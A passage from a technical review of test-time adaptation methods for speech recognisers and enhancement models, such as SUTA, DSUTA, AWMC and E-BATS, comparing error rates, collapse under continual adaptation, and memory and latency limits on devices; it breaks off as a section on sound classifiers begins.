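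Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AQA-TTRL*, achieved much larger gains with a different procedure, which they used to adapt two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio and text. The model generates 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewards new answers that match it. The updates are larger when more of the 64 answers agree, and the researchers found that the level of agreement was a good indicator of whether the pseudo-label was correct.

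Each update compares four new answers. If all four are the same, they receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing. This often happens when the model is confident, which is also when the pseudo-label is most reliable. The method therefore generates up to three groups of four and uses the first group in which the answers differ.

Average accuracy on four sets of questions about speech, music and other sounds rose from 64.4% to 68.8% for the version with 7 billion parameters, and from 53.8% to 64.9% for the version with 3 billion. Majority voting without adaptation reached 65.6% and 55.3%, so the adapted models were more accurate than the pseudo-labels they learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's tolerance of wrong labels. But the reward also favoured answers in the requested format, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from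 better formatting and how much from better understanding.

These gains are weak evidence that a model can adapt to one noisy recording. Zhang and colleagues updated all the weights for 100 to 500 steps on questions from the test set, then measured accuracy on the same set. They didn't add noise or echo, so the model may have adapted more to the style of the questions than to unfamiliar sound. They also didn't reset the model between questions, so it could learn from thousands of them before giving its final answers.

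## Carrying adaptation across a stream of recordings

SUTA restores the source weights after every recording, so it has only a few seconds of audio to learn from, which may be too little in heavy noise. *Dynamic Model-bank Test-time Adaptation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared adaptation methods on audiobook sentences mixed with ten kinds of noise, each at 5 dB. With the noise of neighbours, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 120.1% before adaptation, 112.3% with SUTA, and 68.1% when SUTA kept its changes from one sentence to the next.

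In all nine other noises, however, SUTA did worse when it kept its changes. With the sound of a shutting door, a mild disturbance, the source model had a WER of 19.4%. SUTA lowered this to 15.0% with resets but raised it to 23.2% without them. Accumulated errors evidently outweighed whatever the model had learned from earlier recordings.

### How errors accumulate

*Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee and Chang, 2024) traces the problem to a feedback loop. For example, if an update makes the letter E slightly too likely, the model might output E in a few frames of the next recording where the speaker said something else. The entropy loss then raises the probability of E in those frames, so the model starts the following recording with a stronger bias. Eventually, a few classes may receive almost all the probability whatever the input, which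 is one form of collapse.

A model can also forget without collapsing. Its updates overwrite what it learned in training, so it may handle the current noise well but do badly once the noise stops. SUTA makes ten updates per recording, so a stream of 10,000 recordings without resets involves about 100,000 updates.

The form of collapse depends on the loss. *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior* (2026) adapts a model that removes noise from recordings, using a second model of what clean speech is like. If the adaptation continued from one recording to the next, the enhancement model would eventually produce typical speech unrelated to its input. The method therefore restores the original weights for every recording and needs only one second of noisy speech to adapt.

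Continual adaptation does not always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested image classifiers, without resets, on 256 batches that cycled through six severe corruptions. Two of the corruptions returned after 160 batches of other kinds. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second, and none of the three methods tested showed a lasting decline.

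Those classifiers learned from batches, where one misleading image has limited influence, but a recogniser usually receives one recording at a time. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) studies the equivalent case for images and warns that, with no batch to average over, small errors can accumulate over thousands of updates until the model collapses. SAR, which has a rule for restoring the source weights, still collapsed occasionally in the paper's tests. Averaging over the frames of one recording helps less than averaging over a batch, because the frames share a speaker and a background, so a bias that affects the whole recording remains.

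### AWMC's anchor, chaser and leader

An obvious safeguard is to keep the source model available as a fixed point of reference. AWMC, which Lee, Kim and Chang introduced in 2023, does this with three versions of the recogniser:

- The anchor is the source model. It provides the initial pseudo-labels for each recording, and its weights never change.
- The chaser learns from the pseudo-labels and carries its new weights forward.
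- The leader is a moving average of the chaser's weights over time. Its steadier predictions refine the pseudo-labels.

For example, if the leader's previous weights make up 99% of the average, a bad update to the chaser moves the leader only 1% of the way towards the chaser's new weights. The anchor's weights stay fixed, so the chaser's mistakes cannot affect it.

This design largely prevents collapse, but it ties the adapted model to a teacher that may be wrong about most words. With neighbour noise, AWMC raised the WER from the source model's 120.1% to 131.9%. It did much better where the anchor was more accurate. With typing noise, for example, it lowered the WER from 25.8% to 18.0%, close to SUTA's 17.4%.

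Lee and Chang, who both worked on AWMC, later argued that a frozen reference limits how far a model can adapt. Their alternative, continual momentum filtering, lets the reference move slowly. After each update it makes three weighted averages:

1. It pulls the reference slightly back towards the source weights.
2. It moves the reference slightly towards the newly adapted weights.
3. It pulls the adapted weights slightly towards the reference.

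For example, if a weight has a source value of 1.0, a reference value of 1.2 and a newly adapted value of 2.0, and each pull covers a tenth of the distance, the reference first falls to 1.18, toward the source, and then rises to 1.26, toward the adapted value. The adapted weight then falls to 1.93, toward the reference. A lasting change in conditions can gradually shift the reference, while a brief one has little effect. The full method also adjusts the size of the second step as it goes, using a Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

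Lee and Chang tested one classifier on images that changed across six styles. Its error was 53.6% without adaptation, 76.8% with Tent, 46.9% with a method that averages in the frozen source weights, and 44.5% with the moving reference. Most of the benefit came from having any reference, even a fixed one.

### DSUTA's fast and slow weights

Dynamic SUTA (DSUTA), which Lin, Huang and Lee introduced in 2024, separates what the model keeps from what it learns for a single utterance. It carries forward one set of weights, called the slow weights. For each utterance it makes a copy of them, adapts the copy with SUTA's loss, produces the transcript and discards the copy. If φ is the slow weights and A is the adaptation procedure, the weights used for utterance xₜ are

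θₜ = A(φ, xₜ)

After every five utterances, DSUTA updates φ to lower the average loss over those five. It then clears the stored recordings.

Each utterance therefore starts from weights that already suit the recent noise, and the fast adaptation adjusts them to the speaker and sentence. If the fast adaptation goes wrong, its result is discarded with the copy. Averaging over five utterances also favours changes that help all of them, such as a correction for a steady hum, over changes that suit only one.

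The slow weights can still drift, and they can become unsuitable when the noise changes. Wang and colleagues also object that DSUTA has to keep recent audio until the next slow update, which may be unacceptable where privacy rules forbid storing recordings.

### When to reset

DSUTA resets automatically when there are signs that the carried-over weights have stopped helping. For each utterance, it subtracts the loss with the source weights from the loss with the adapted weights, so a negative difference means that adaptation has lowered the loss. It uses the difference because some utterances are harder for any version of the model, and a hard utterance alone shouldn't cause a reset.

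The method first records these differences over a run of utterances to establish their usual mean and standard deviation. It then compares the average of each new group of five with that norm:

z = (average of five − usual mean) / (standard deviation / √5)

Suppose the usual mean is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05. If the next five utterances average −0.04, then

z = (−0.04 + 0.10) / (0.05 / 2.24) = 0.06 / 0.022 ≈ 2.7

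This exceeds the threshold of 2, so the test signals a change. The adapted weights still have a lower loss than the source weights, but their advantage has shrunk by more than chance would usually explain. A single utterance at −0.04 would be only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, but an average of five varies less than a single value, and the square root of five accounts for this.

The method also has a patience rule, which delays the reset until the test signals a change repeatedly. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of groups would exceed the threshold by chance. A stream of 10,000 utterances contains 2,000 groups of five, so resetting at every signal would cause about 45 false resets. Requiring two signals in a row would cut this to about one, if the groups were independent. However, the model keeps using weights that may no longer fit while the reset is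 delayed.

The test for when to reset uses the same kind of loss as the adaptation, so it may not detect that the weights have drifted towards confident mistakes.

### Results on changing noise

Lin, Huang and Lee built three streams to test these methods. The easy and hard streams each have 2,500 utterances and go through five noises in turn. The long stream has 10,000 utterances and switches at random among all ten noises, staying with each for 20 to 500 utterances. Wang and colleagues give these WERs for wav2vec 2.0 Base:

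| Method | Easy | Hard | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 32.7% | 74.6% | 61.0% |
| SUTA, reset after each utterance | 24.0% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| SUTA without resets | 37.3% | 83.6% | 100.3% |
| AWMC | 25.8% | 66.1% | 60.6% |
| DSUTA without resets | 24.0% | 45.6% | 43.2% |
| DSUTA, resets at fixed intervals | 22.8% | 49.4% | 45.2% |
| DSUTA, automatic resets | 22.7% | 39.8% | 35.8% |

On the long stream, SUTA without resets has a word error rate (WER) of about 100%. AWMC avoids this but barely improves on the source model. Separating the fast and slow weights accounts for most of DSUTA's advantage, since even without resets DSUTA's WER is 10 points below ordinary SUTA's. Automatic resets lower DSUTA's WER by another 7.4 points.

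The timing of the resets matters. Resetting at fixed intervals raised the WER on the hard and long streams, probably because many of the resets discarded weights that still suited the noise.

Lin, Huang and Lee also tried resetting DSUTA at the true noise boundaries, which a real system would not know. This gave a WER of 39.5% on the long stream, 3.7 points worse than the automatic resets. The boundaries mark where the noise label changes, which is not always where the best weights change. An air conditioner and a vacuum cleaner both make a steady, broad sound, so weights adapted to one may be a better starting point for the other than the source weights are. Resetting at every boundary discards those adapted weights, which is especially wasteful before a segment of only 20 utterances, since that allows just four slow updates before the next reset.

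The automatic test can also reset the model mid-segment if the weights have begun to drift, whereas resets at the true boundaries happen only when the noise changes. The overall WERs don't show how much each explanation contributes. The streams also consist of one kind of speech with noise added by computer. In a real conversation, the speaker, the room and the noise may all change at different times.

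### Where carrying over fails

Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a wider range of recordings, and their results for DSUTA are much less favourable. The first five rows are for wav2vec 2.0 Base:

| Recordings | Source model | SUTA | SUTA without resets | DSUTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 8.6% | 7.3% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| Lightest Gaussian noise | 13.9% | 10.9% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
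| Heaviest Gaussian noise | 54.5% | 34.1% | 37.0% | 24.1% |
| CHiME-3, four places in one stream | 34.2% | 26.8% | 32.6% | 24.1% |
| Common Voice | 36.8% | 31.5% | 135.0% | 36.1% |
| Common Voice, HuBERT Large | 21.4% | 18.4% | 90.0% | 27.4% |

In mild noise DSUTA does worse than SUTA, and on clean audiobooks it does slightly worse than no adaptation. When the sound is already close to the training data, the slow weights have little to learn, so the harm from carrying errors forward outweighs the benefit. But in heavy noise, DSUTA's WER is 10 points lower than SUTA's.

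The noise level at which carrying adaptation from one recording to the next becomes worthwhile depends on the model. With wav2vec 2.0, DSUTA starts to outperform SUTA at the middle noise level, where the source model has a WER of 24.4%. With HuBERT Large, it does so only at the heaviest level, where the source model's WER is 12.8%. A developer therefore can't use the same error rate as a threshold for every model.

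A high error rate also doesn't guarantee that carrying adaptation forward will help. Common Voice is harder for wav2vec 2.0 than CHiME-3, but DSUTA removes almost none of the errors on Common Voice and makes HuBERT Large considerably worse. Common Voice clips differ in accent, microphone and surroundings, so what the model learns from one may be irrelevant or harmful for the next.

Dong and colleagues suggest that frequent weight updates cause forgetting. That is plausible, but these results could also arise if the slow weights suited earlier speakers better than the current one. Running the adapted model on clean audiobooks after the Common Voice stream would help separate the two explanations, since only forgetting should raise its WER there much above 8.6%.

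On CHiME-3, SUTA without resets or other safeguards had a WER of 26.5% when it adapted to each of the four places separately, slightly better than ordinary SUTA. Its WER rose to 32.6% when the places followed one another in a single stream, while DSUTA's barely changed, from 24.0% to 24.1%. The combined stream is also longer, so SUTA's rise may come partly from the extra updates.

Carrying adaptation over can still help when the speaker changes. On a collection of children's speech, Wang and colleagues measured a WER of 60.1% for the source model, 53.3% for SUTA, 49.3% for DSUTA and 197.5% for SUTA without resets. Children's voices differ from adults' in some consistent ways, such as higher pitch, which may give DSUTA's slow weights something useful to learn.

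### Keeping a bank of models

When DSUTA resets, it discards everything in its slow weights, so if a noise stops and later returns, the model has to adapt to it again. Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Model-Bank adaptation keeps several adapted versions of the recogniser so that a reset affects only some of them. Every version begins as a copy of the source model, and only one is active at the start.

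For each recording, the method selects versions that pass two tests:

- The version's confidence must be high enough compared with the source model's confidence on the same recording.
- Its predictions must not vary too much when small changes are made to the recording, such as a shift in pitch, volume or timing.

Both limits depend on the source model's own results for that recording, so a difficult recording doesn't automatically rule out every version. The method adapts the selected versions with SUTA's loss and averages their predictions to produce the transcript. The paper's description puts the prediction before the update, but its algorithm puts it after. The stored weights of each selected version then become a weighted average, 94% old and 6% adapted. If the adapted weights stayed the same for ten recordings, the stored weights would move 46% of the way towards them.

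The method resets a version to the source weights once it has had too many updates or has gone unused for too long. If no version passes both tests, the method replaces the most heavily updated ones with fresh copies. Unlike DSUTA, it doesn't need to store earlier recordings.

The bank improves only slightly on DSUTA with automatic resets, and removing its parts one at a time shows what it depends on:

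| Version | Easy | Hard | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSUTA, automatic resets | 22.7% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Full model bank | 22.0% | 39.2% | 35.0% |
| Without the confidence test | 22.4% | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Without the variation test | 22.3% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| Without resets of individual versions | 22.3% | 42.5% | 44.5% |

The bank still needs resets. Without them, it does worse on the long stream than DSUTA without resets, so averaging several models does not by itself prevent collapse. The variation test matters far more than the confidence test, which fits the earlier evidence that a recogniser can give high confidence to a wrong transcript.

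A version that predicted blanks for every recording could pass both tests, because its predictions would be confident and consistent. The limit on the number of updates would eventually remove it, which may be why the resets matter so much.

Wang and colleagues report the lowest error for airport announcements with a bank of six versions. On the long stream, the bank improves on DSUTA by only 0.8 points, and on babble it does slightly worse, with a WER of 34.1% against 33.2%. They tested only wav2vec 2.0, and all their recordings except the children's speech had artificial noise. The bank's main advantage may be that it needs no stored audio, rather than its accuracy.

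A system can also carry forward information other than changed weights. Dong and colleagues, for example, smooth a small correction vector across utterances while the recogniser's weights stay fixed. *Continual Residual Memory for Gradient-Free Test-Time Adaptation in Speech Enhancement* (Shan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to noise removal. Because an enhancement model may remove some speech along with the noise, the method estimates from the current utterance how much of the discarded sound to restore, then refines the estimate using a memory of patterns from earlier utterances.

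The method limits how much sound it can restore, and its memory is the only part that changes during use. It improved on the unadapted enhancement model in all seven reported measures on three test sets. A bad memory can still distort the output, but clearing the memory returns the system to its original state. These results are for enhancement, and cleaner-sounding speech does not always reduce recognition errors.

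### Choosing between episodic and continual adaptation

Episodic adaptation is the safer default for a CTC recogniser. It suits a service that receives unrelated clips from many people, as in Common Voice, and speech that is already close to the training data. It also suits short sessions, because someone who dictates three messages will finish before DSUTA makes its first slow update.

Continual adaptation is worth trying when the source model makes many errors and their cause persists from one recording to the next. A worker giving voice commands beside the same loud machine all day meets both conditions. A call centre may meet neither, even if every call is noisy, because the caller, phone and background change each time.

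Adapted state should carry over between recordings that share the condition the model is adapting to. If the noise comes from a particular place, the state can be kept for the device installed there. If the difficulty is a person's voice, the state should be tied to that person's account and kept separate from everyone else's. Sharing one adapted model among all users would mix unrelated conditions and let a malicious user corrupt the model for others.

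Leaving out SUTA's resets is almost always a poor choice. A continual method needs an untouched copy of the source model, a limit on how long adapted weights are kept, and a way to detect when those weights no longer help. Known events such as the end of a call are good times to reset, but the results on the long stream suggest that a change in background noise alone does not always justify a reset.

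Before choosing, a developer can test both kinds of adaptation on a labelled stream of recordings in their expected order of arrival. Shuffling the recordings would break up the runs of similar acoustic conditions that continual adaptation depends on. The stream should be as long as the longest period between resets, because a method that helps over the first hundred recordings may have collapsed by the thousandth.

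## Adapting within the memory and time a device has

The experiments on SUTA, CEA and DSUTA ran on desktop and workstation graphics processors (GPUs), which have many gigabytes of fast memory and don't run on batteries. A phone or a hearing aid has much less memory and limited power. Whether it can adapt a recogniser depends largely on how the method computes its updates, because computing gradients takes far more memory than transcribing.

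### Why gradients take so much memory

A recogniser that only transcribes can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the loss and needs those outputs again. If a layer multiplies an input x by a weight w to give y, then

gradient for w = x × gradient for y

so x has to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer.

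Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ZO-ASR*, measured the GPU memory needed to run and train Whisper large-v3. Running the model took 9.5 GB, while training all its weights with Adam, a common optimiser, took 56.4 GB. Training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, still took 37.8 GB. The share of weights that change is a poor guide to memory use, although Wu and colleagues call their method memory-efficient because it changes so few. It is hard to save memory with SUTA because it updates the convolutional front end, so the backward pass must go through every layer above it.

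Longer recordings need more memory because every frame adds outputs to store. In wav2vec 2.0, the first convolutional layer alone produces 3,200 vectors of 512 numbers per second. For a 30-second clip, that is 49 million numbers, or about 0.2 GB. The Transformer's memory use can grow faster than the recording's length, since it compares every frame with every other. Three seconds of speech give about 22,500 pairs of frames per layer, while 30 seconds give about 2.25 million, 100 times as many. Software that stores all these comparisons soon runs short of memory. To save memory, Lin and colleagues excluded recordings longer than 20 seconds, about 1% of the data, from their DSUTA experiments.

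Computing gradients also takes time. *AdaShadow* (2024) reports that the backward pass took over half the total delay of one adaptation method on a Jetson NX, a small computer for running neural networks. But the overhead varies with the model and method. *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark of adaptation on small devices, measured only 8% more peak memory on a Raspberry Pi for a method called SHOT than for the unadapted model.

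### What each device can spare

On a phone, an app's peak memory must stay under a hard limit, because exceeding it even briefly may crash the app. Delay and energy use matter too. *NPUsper* (2026) presents a live transcription system for phone processors and reports its delay per word, speed and energy use. The papers on SUTA, DSUTA, CEA and E-BATS don't report energy use, so the effect of these methods on a phone's battery is unknown.

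A hearing aid has to deliver sound within milliseconds. *RT-Tango* (Benslimane, Chouteau and colleagues, 2026) describes a noise-removal system for hearing aids with a latency as low as 8 milliseconds. *Feasibility of Time-Domain DNN-Based Speech Enhancement on Embedded FPGA for Hearing Aids* (2026) uses an encoder that adds 2.63 milliseconds. Neither system adapts, and any adaptation would have to run alongside the sound processing, because waiting for an update would delay what the wearer hears.

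A server has more memory but shares it among users. If adapting to one long clip takes 6 to 12 GB, a 24 GB GPU can handle only two to four clips at once.

### E-BATS

E-BATS (Dong et al., NeurIPS 2025) adapts a CTC recogniser using only forward passes. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a single correction vector to the front end's output.

The idea comes from measuring how noise moves that output. Dong and colleagues averaged the front end's vectors over each recording and compared these averages for clean and unfamiliar speech. They measured how far the centre of the averages moved (the mean shift) and how much their spread and shape changed (the covariance shift). The mean shift was 7.8 times the covariance shift for Gaussian noise, 3.8 times for mixed environments and 2.0 times for speaking style. If the averages have mostly moved together in one direction, moving them back should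 undo much of the damage.

These ratios suggest that the method should help more with steady noise than with an unfamiliar way of speaking. They don't prove that one correction suits every frame, because averaging over a recording hides how the noise varies between frames.

For each recording, E-BATS takes these steps:

1. Run the front end to get a vector of 512 numbers for each frame.
2. Sample 50 candidate correction vectors.
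3. Add each candidate to every frame's vector and run the result through the rest of the model.
4. Score the 50 outputs with a loss that needs no transcript.
5. Use the scores to choose where to sample next, and repeat until the best score stops improving.
6. Use the candidate with the lowest loss to produce the transcript.

For example, if a hum raises one of the 512 numbers by 0.5 in every frame, a correction of −0.5 to that number removes the hum's effect.

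### How CMA-ES searches without gradients

Steps 2 and 5 use the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) to sample candidates from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, covariance matrix and step size. The mean sets the centre of the search, the covariance matrix sets the directions in which candidates vary most, and the step size sets how widely they spread.

After each round, CMA-ES ranks the candidates by loss and moves the mean towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have lowered the loss and adjusts the step size. Suppose the correction is a single number, the mean is 0, and candidates of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 have losses of 3.0, 2.2, 1.4 and 1.6. A simple version of the search would average the best two and centre the next round on 0.75. CMA-ES needs only the losses, so the model can discard its intermediate outputs as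 it does in ordinary transcription.

E-BATS doesn't start each search from scratch. After each recording, it sets the starting mean for the next to

new start = 0.9 × old start + 0.1 × final mean of this search

and smooths the covariance and step size in the same way. The 0.9 is the setting for wav2vec 2.0, and HuBERT uses 0.8. This carries information about a persistent noise forward without letting one recording move the search very far.

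### Scoring the candidates

The loss has three parts:

loss = entropy + 2 × utterance distance + c × token distance

E-BATS computes the entropy without blank frames, as in SUTA. For the utterance distance, it averages the vectors in each Transformer layer over the recording and measures their squared distance from stored averages for clean source speech. It computes the token distance similarly for each letter, using the model's predictions as pseudo-labels. The token distance's weight c falls from 2 to 1 as the other losses rise from 0 to 5, because the predicted letters are less reliable when those losses are high.

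The utterance distance can be essential. On a stream mixing the four CHiME-3 environments, without smoothing between recordings, adapting with entropy alone gave a WER of 49.6%, much worse than the unadapted model's 34.2%. Adding the utterance distance lowered it to 25.5%, and adding the token distance lowered it to 25.4%. With entropy alone, 37.5% of the outputs were useless, nearly all of them a single repeated character, compared with 0.6% when the utterance distance was added. The 49.6% came from a lucky run, since three runs with different random seeds averaged 64.3%.

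Yet when Dong and colleagues kept the smoothing and adapted to each environment separately, entropy alone gave 24.5%, only half a point worse than the full loss. The two tests differed in both the smoothing and the steadiness of the conditions, so they don't show which of these prevented the collapse.

### Accuracy without gradients

Dong and colleagues compared E-BATS with methods that use gradients and with FOA, a forward-only method from image recognition. FOA also uses CMA-ES, but places its trainable vectors beside the Transformer's input instead of adding them to the front end's output. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) covers this kind of method for classifying emotions. The WERs were:

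| Model and method | Gradients | Gaussian noise, mean | CHiME-3, mixed | TED talks | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, unadapted | – | 28.2% | 34.2% | 13.2% | 36.8% |
| SUTA | Yes | 18.6% | 26.8% | 11.9% | 31.5% |
| DSUTA | Yes | 16.4% | 24.1% | 12.7% | 36.1% |
| FOA | No | 24.8% | 31.1% | 13.3% | 38.2% |
| E-BATS | No | 15.6% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| HuBERT Large, unadapted | – | 7.5% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 21.4% |
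| SUTA | Yes | 5.8% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 18.4% |
| DSUTA | Yes | 6.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 27.4% |
| FOA | No | 7.7% | 16.7% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
| E-BATS | No | 6.4% | 14.0% | 9.3% | 20.1% |

E-BATS clearly beats FOA on wav2vec 2.0, and much of the gap seems to come from where each method applies its correction. When Dong and colleagues moved E-BATS's vectors to the Transformer's input, WER on CHiME-3 rose from 24.0% to 34.2%, no better than without adaptation.

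How E-BATS compares with gradient methods depends on the recogniser. On wav2vec 2.0, E-BATS is about as good as the better of SUTA and DSUTA, except on TED talks. On HuBERT Large, SUTA does better than E-BATS in three of the four columns, and E-BATS does slightly worse on TED talks than the unadapted model. The talks are mostly clean and differ in speaking style, and the measured mean shift for speaking style was small.

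Most of E-BATS's advantage over SUTA on the mixed CHiME-3 stream comes from carrying the search forward from one recording to the next. When Dong and colleagues restarted the search for every recording, E-BATS's WER was 26.5%, close to SUTA's 26.8%.

### Less memory, more computation

E-BATS's clearest advantage is its low memory use. With HuBERT Large on TED talks, its peak GPU memory rose from about 1.1 GB for one second of audio to just over 1.9 GB for 35 seconds, while four gradient methods needed 6 to 12 GB for 30 seconds. In the conference abstract, Dong and colleagues report that E-BATS uses 2.0 to 6.4 times less memory than gradient methods. Much of the memory it still needs holds the model itself, whose roughly 300 million weights take up over a gigabyte at four bytes each. E-BATS's total memory use is still high for a phone app, and the measurements come from an A100, a data-centre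 GPU.

Searching takes much more computation, however. In tests on recordings from a café, most of the benefit came within 25 rounds. With 50 candidates per round, that is 1,250 runs of the Transformer for one recording. Ten gradient updates take roughly as much computation as 30 forward runs, if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe E-BATS as theoretically more efficient than DSUTA. They compare the computation needed to update the search, which scales with 512³ (134 million), with the number of weights in the model. But they give too little importance to the 50 forward runs in each round, and wav2vec 2.0 Base has only about 90 million weights.

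They acknowledge that the search adds delay, because their implementation handles much of the work in sequence. Running the candidates together would be faster but need more memory. A shorter search may be a better compromise. On the café recordings, WER was 58.7% without adaptation, 45.1% with SUTA and 37.9% with the full search. Five rounds of 50 candidates gave 40.8%, and 25 rounds of 10 gave 41.8%. Both used a fifth of the full search's computation and kept over 80% of its improvement.

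E-BATS also needs the stored averages from source speech. They take up a few megabytes at most, but someone has to compute them from suitable data. A developer can do this before release, while a company that downloads a model trained on private recordings may have no such data.

### Estimating the gradient instead

Niu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, single out E-BATS as the exception among speech methods that mostly rely on backpropagation. Peng and colleagues offer another way to avoid it, which still changes the weights. Their method shifts the weights by a small random amount εz, measures the loss, shifts them the opposite way and measures it again:

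estimated gradient = z × [loss(θ + εz) − loss(θ − εz)] / 2ε

If the first loss is higher, the update moves the weights against z. A single estimate is very noisy, so the method combines several. It can also regenerate each random z from a short seed instead of storing it. Fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 this way took 9.6 GB of memory, almost the same as running it. The method can also use the stored seeds and loss differences to undo its updates, so it doesn't need a spare copy of the source model.

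This approach is slower than using ordinary gradients. When it was applied to SUTA's procedure on noisy audiobooks, ten steps took 0.61 seconds per second of audio and lowered WER from 24.5% to 20.1%. A hundred steps took 6.14 seconds and lowered it to 17.1%. Ordinary gradients reached 16.1% in 0.12 seconds. With more than about 16 steps, adaptation takes longer than the speech itself, even on the GPUs that Peng and colleagues used.

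### Published running times

The published times use different units and hardware:

| Method | Time | GPU | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUTA, 10 updates | 0.115 s per second of audio | RTX 3090 | Not specified |
| SUTA, 10 updates | 0.080 s per second of audio | RTX 3080 Ti | Long stream of changing noise |
| DSUTA, 5 updates | 0.062 s per second of audio | RTX 3080 Ti | Same stream |
| DSUTA with automatic resets | 0.066 s per second of audio | RTX 3080 Ti | Same stream |
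| SGEM | 0.186 s per second of audio | RTX 3080 Ti | Same stream |
| AWMC | 0.187 s per second of audio | RTX 3080 Ti | Same stream |
| CEA | 1.07 s per utterance | A5000 | Audiobooks |

CEA's figure looks far worse than the others only because it covers a whole utterance. The audiobook recordings average a little over six seconds, so CEA takes about 0.17 seconds per second of audio. SUTA's same ten updates took 44% longer in Lin and colleagues' original test than in the later one, which shows how much hardware and software can affect speed.

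Timings are safer to compare within one paper. Liu and colleagues timed CEA and SUTA on singing with the same GPU, and CEA took 0.879 seconds while SUTA took 0.483. DSUTA made about half as many updates as SUTA, but this reduced the total time by only 23%.

At 0.115 seconds per second of audio on a powerful GPU, a ten-second sentence would add just over a second of waiting, which someone dictating a message might accept. A phone would presumably take longer, but none of these papers measured the time on one.

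### Why these methods don't yet stream

A streaming recogniser transcribes speech while the person is still talking. SUTA, CEA, DSUTA and E-BATS all wait for the utterance to end, because they compute their loss over the whole recording and then run the recording through the adapted model to get the text. Running faster than real time doesn't remove this wait. Liu and colleagues say they did not design CEA for streaming.

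Adapting to short chunks would shorten the wait, but each chunk would contain fewer frames to learn from. An update could also change words the user has already read. The recogniser would also lack the later sound that helps it identify the current word, which reduces accuracy even without adaptation.

A device can also transcribe with the current weights and update them afterwards. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation* (2025) argues that adaptation must run at the same time as the model's normal work, since a separate phase would add too much delay. *BoTTA* instead recommends adapting periodically. A phone might reconcile the two by adapting a second copy of the model while the phone is idle. In copy-machine noise, DSUTA's slow weights had a lower WER than the source model before any adaptation to the current utterance, which offers some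 support for this approach. The phone would still need enough memory for the updates.

A method can also limit memory use by adapting on a short excerpt before processing the full recording, as *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior* does for noise removal. Adapting on a short excerpt may work less well for a speech recogniser, since SUTA is less effective on very short clips.

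### Results on small devices in 2026

Recent on-device recognisers leave little room for adaptation. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) compares more than 50 configurations and recommends a compressed version of NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming. It runs faster than real time on an ordinary processor, with an average WER of 8.20% and a built-in delay of 0.56 seconds. The compression stores weights in 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels. A typical gradient update is much smaller than the gap between two levels, so rounding would erase it. A method like E-BATS, which does not change the weights, might suit such a model better, but Dong and colleagues did not test it on one.

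*Oído* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that runs on a $5 microcontroller. In streaming mode, with a language model, its WER was 4.9% on the easier audiobook test and 11.0% on the harder one, compared with 3.3% and 7.2% when it processed whole utterances. The chip takes almost twice as long to process speech as the speech lasts, so for clips of 3.6 to 10.6 seconds, the final text arrived 4.1 to 11.1 seconds after the clip ended. Ten SUTA-style updates would add roughly a minute of computation for each second of speech, even if the chip had enough memory to run them.

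Adaptation is closer to practical use in noise removal, where the models are smaller. Shan and colleagues added a correction memory to an enhancement model, which raised processing time on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, from 0.034 to 0.039 seconds per second of audio. That is a 14% increase, though the operation count rose by only 2.2%.

*Towards Lightweight Adaptation of Speech Enhancement Models in Real-World Environments* (Cheng and Liu, 2026) is aimed at hearing devices. Its method still uses gradients, but on a network with only 230,144 weights, which it freezes while training 512 additional ones. The original network cleans a recording, the method mixes the result with more noise from the same place, and the adapted network learns to recover the cleaned version. Across a sequence of 111 simulated scenes, this improved the sound in every noise range. Updating all the weights instead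 made speech less intelligible than no adaptation, according to a standard automatic measure.

Cheng and Liu do not report memory use or running time on a device. They update the model 20 times per scene, using 24 two-second clips each time, for a total of 16 minutes of audio (they give the total as 8). A hearing-aid wearer could easily leave a café before the device had collected that much.

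## Adapting classifiers of sounds and emotions

A classifier that labels a clip as a siren, or a caller as angry, outputs one probability distribution for the whole clip, whereas a CTC model outputs one for every frame. Minimizing entropy on a single clip therefore uses only one distribution, and mostly makes the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts.

Sound classifiers usually adapt on batches of clips, which, like batches of images, can mix different conditions and represent classes unevenly. A microphone beside a motorway, for instance, may record almost nothing but engines for hours. Listeners also often disagree about the emotion in a voice, so there may be no single right answer for the model to predict with confidence.

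### Words and other sounds in noise

In *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested several adaptation methods on recordings of single words from two datasets. AudioMNIST contains spoken digits, with only German accents in the training data and other accents added in the test data. SpeechCommands V1 contains 30 words. The researchers mixed the test clips with the sound of washing-up, an exercise bike or a running tap, at 10 and 3 dB.

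Tent was tested on ResNet-50, an image network with batch normalisation that processed the clips as spectrograms. Norm, a simpler variant, only recomputes the batch statistics and needs no gradients. TTT is a form of test-time training whose extra task is to detect time shifts in a clip. CoNMix combines several losses and goes through the whole test set many times before predicting.

These are the error rates with washing-up noise at 10 dB:

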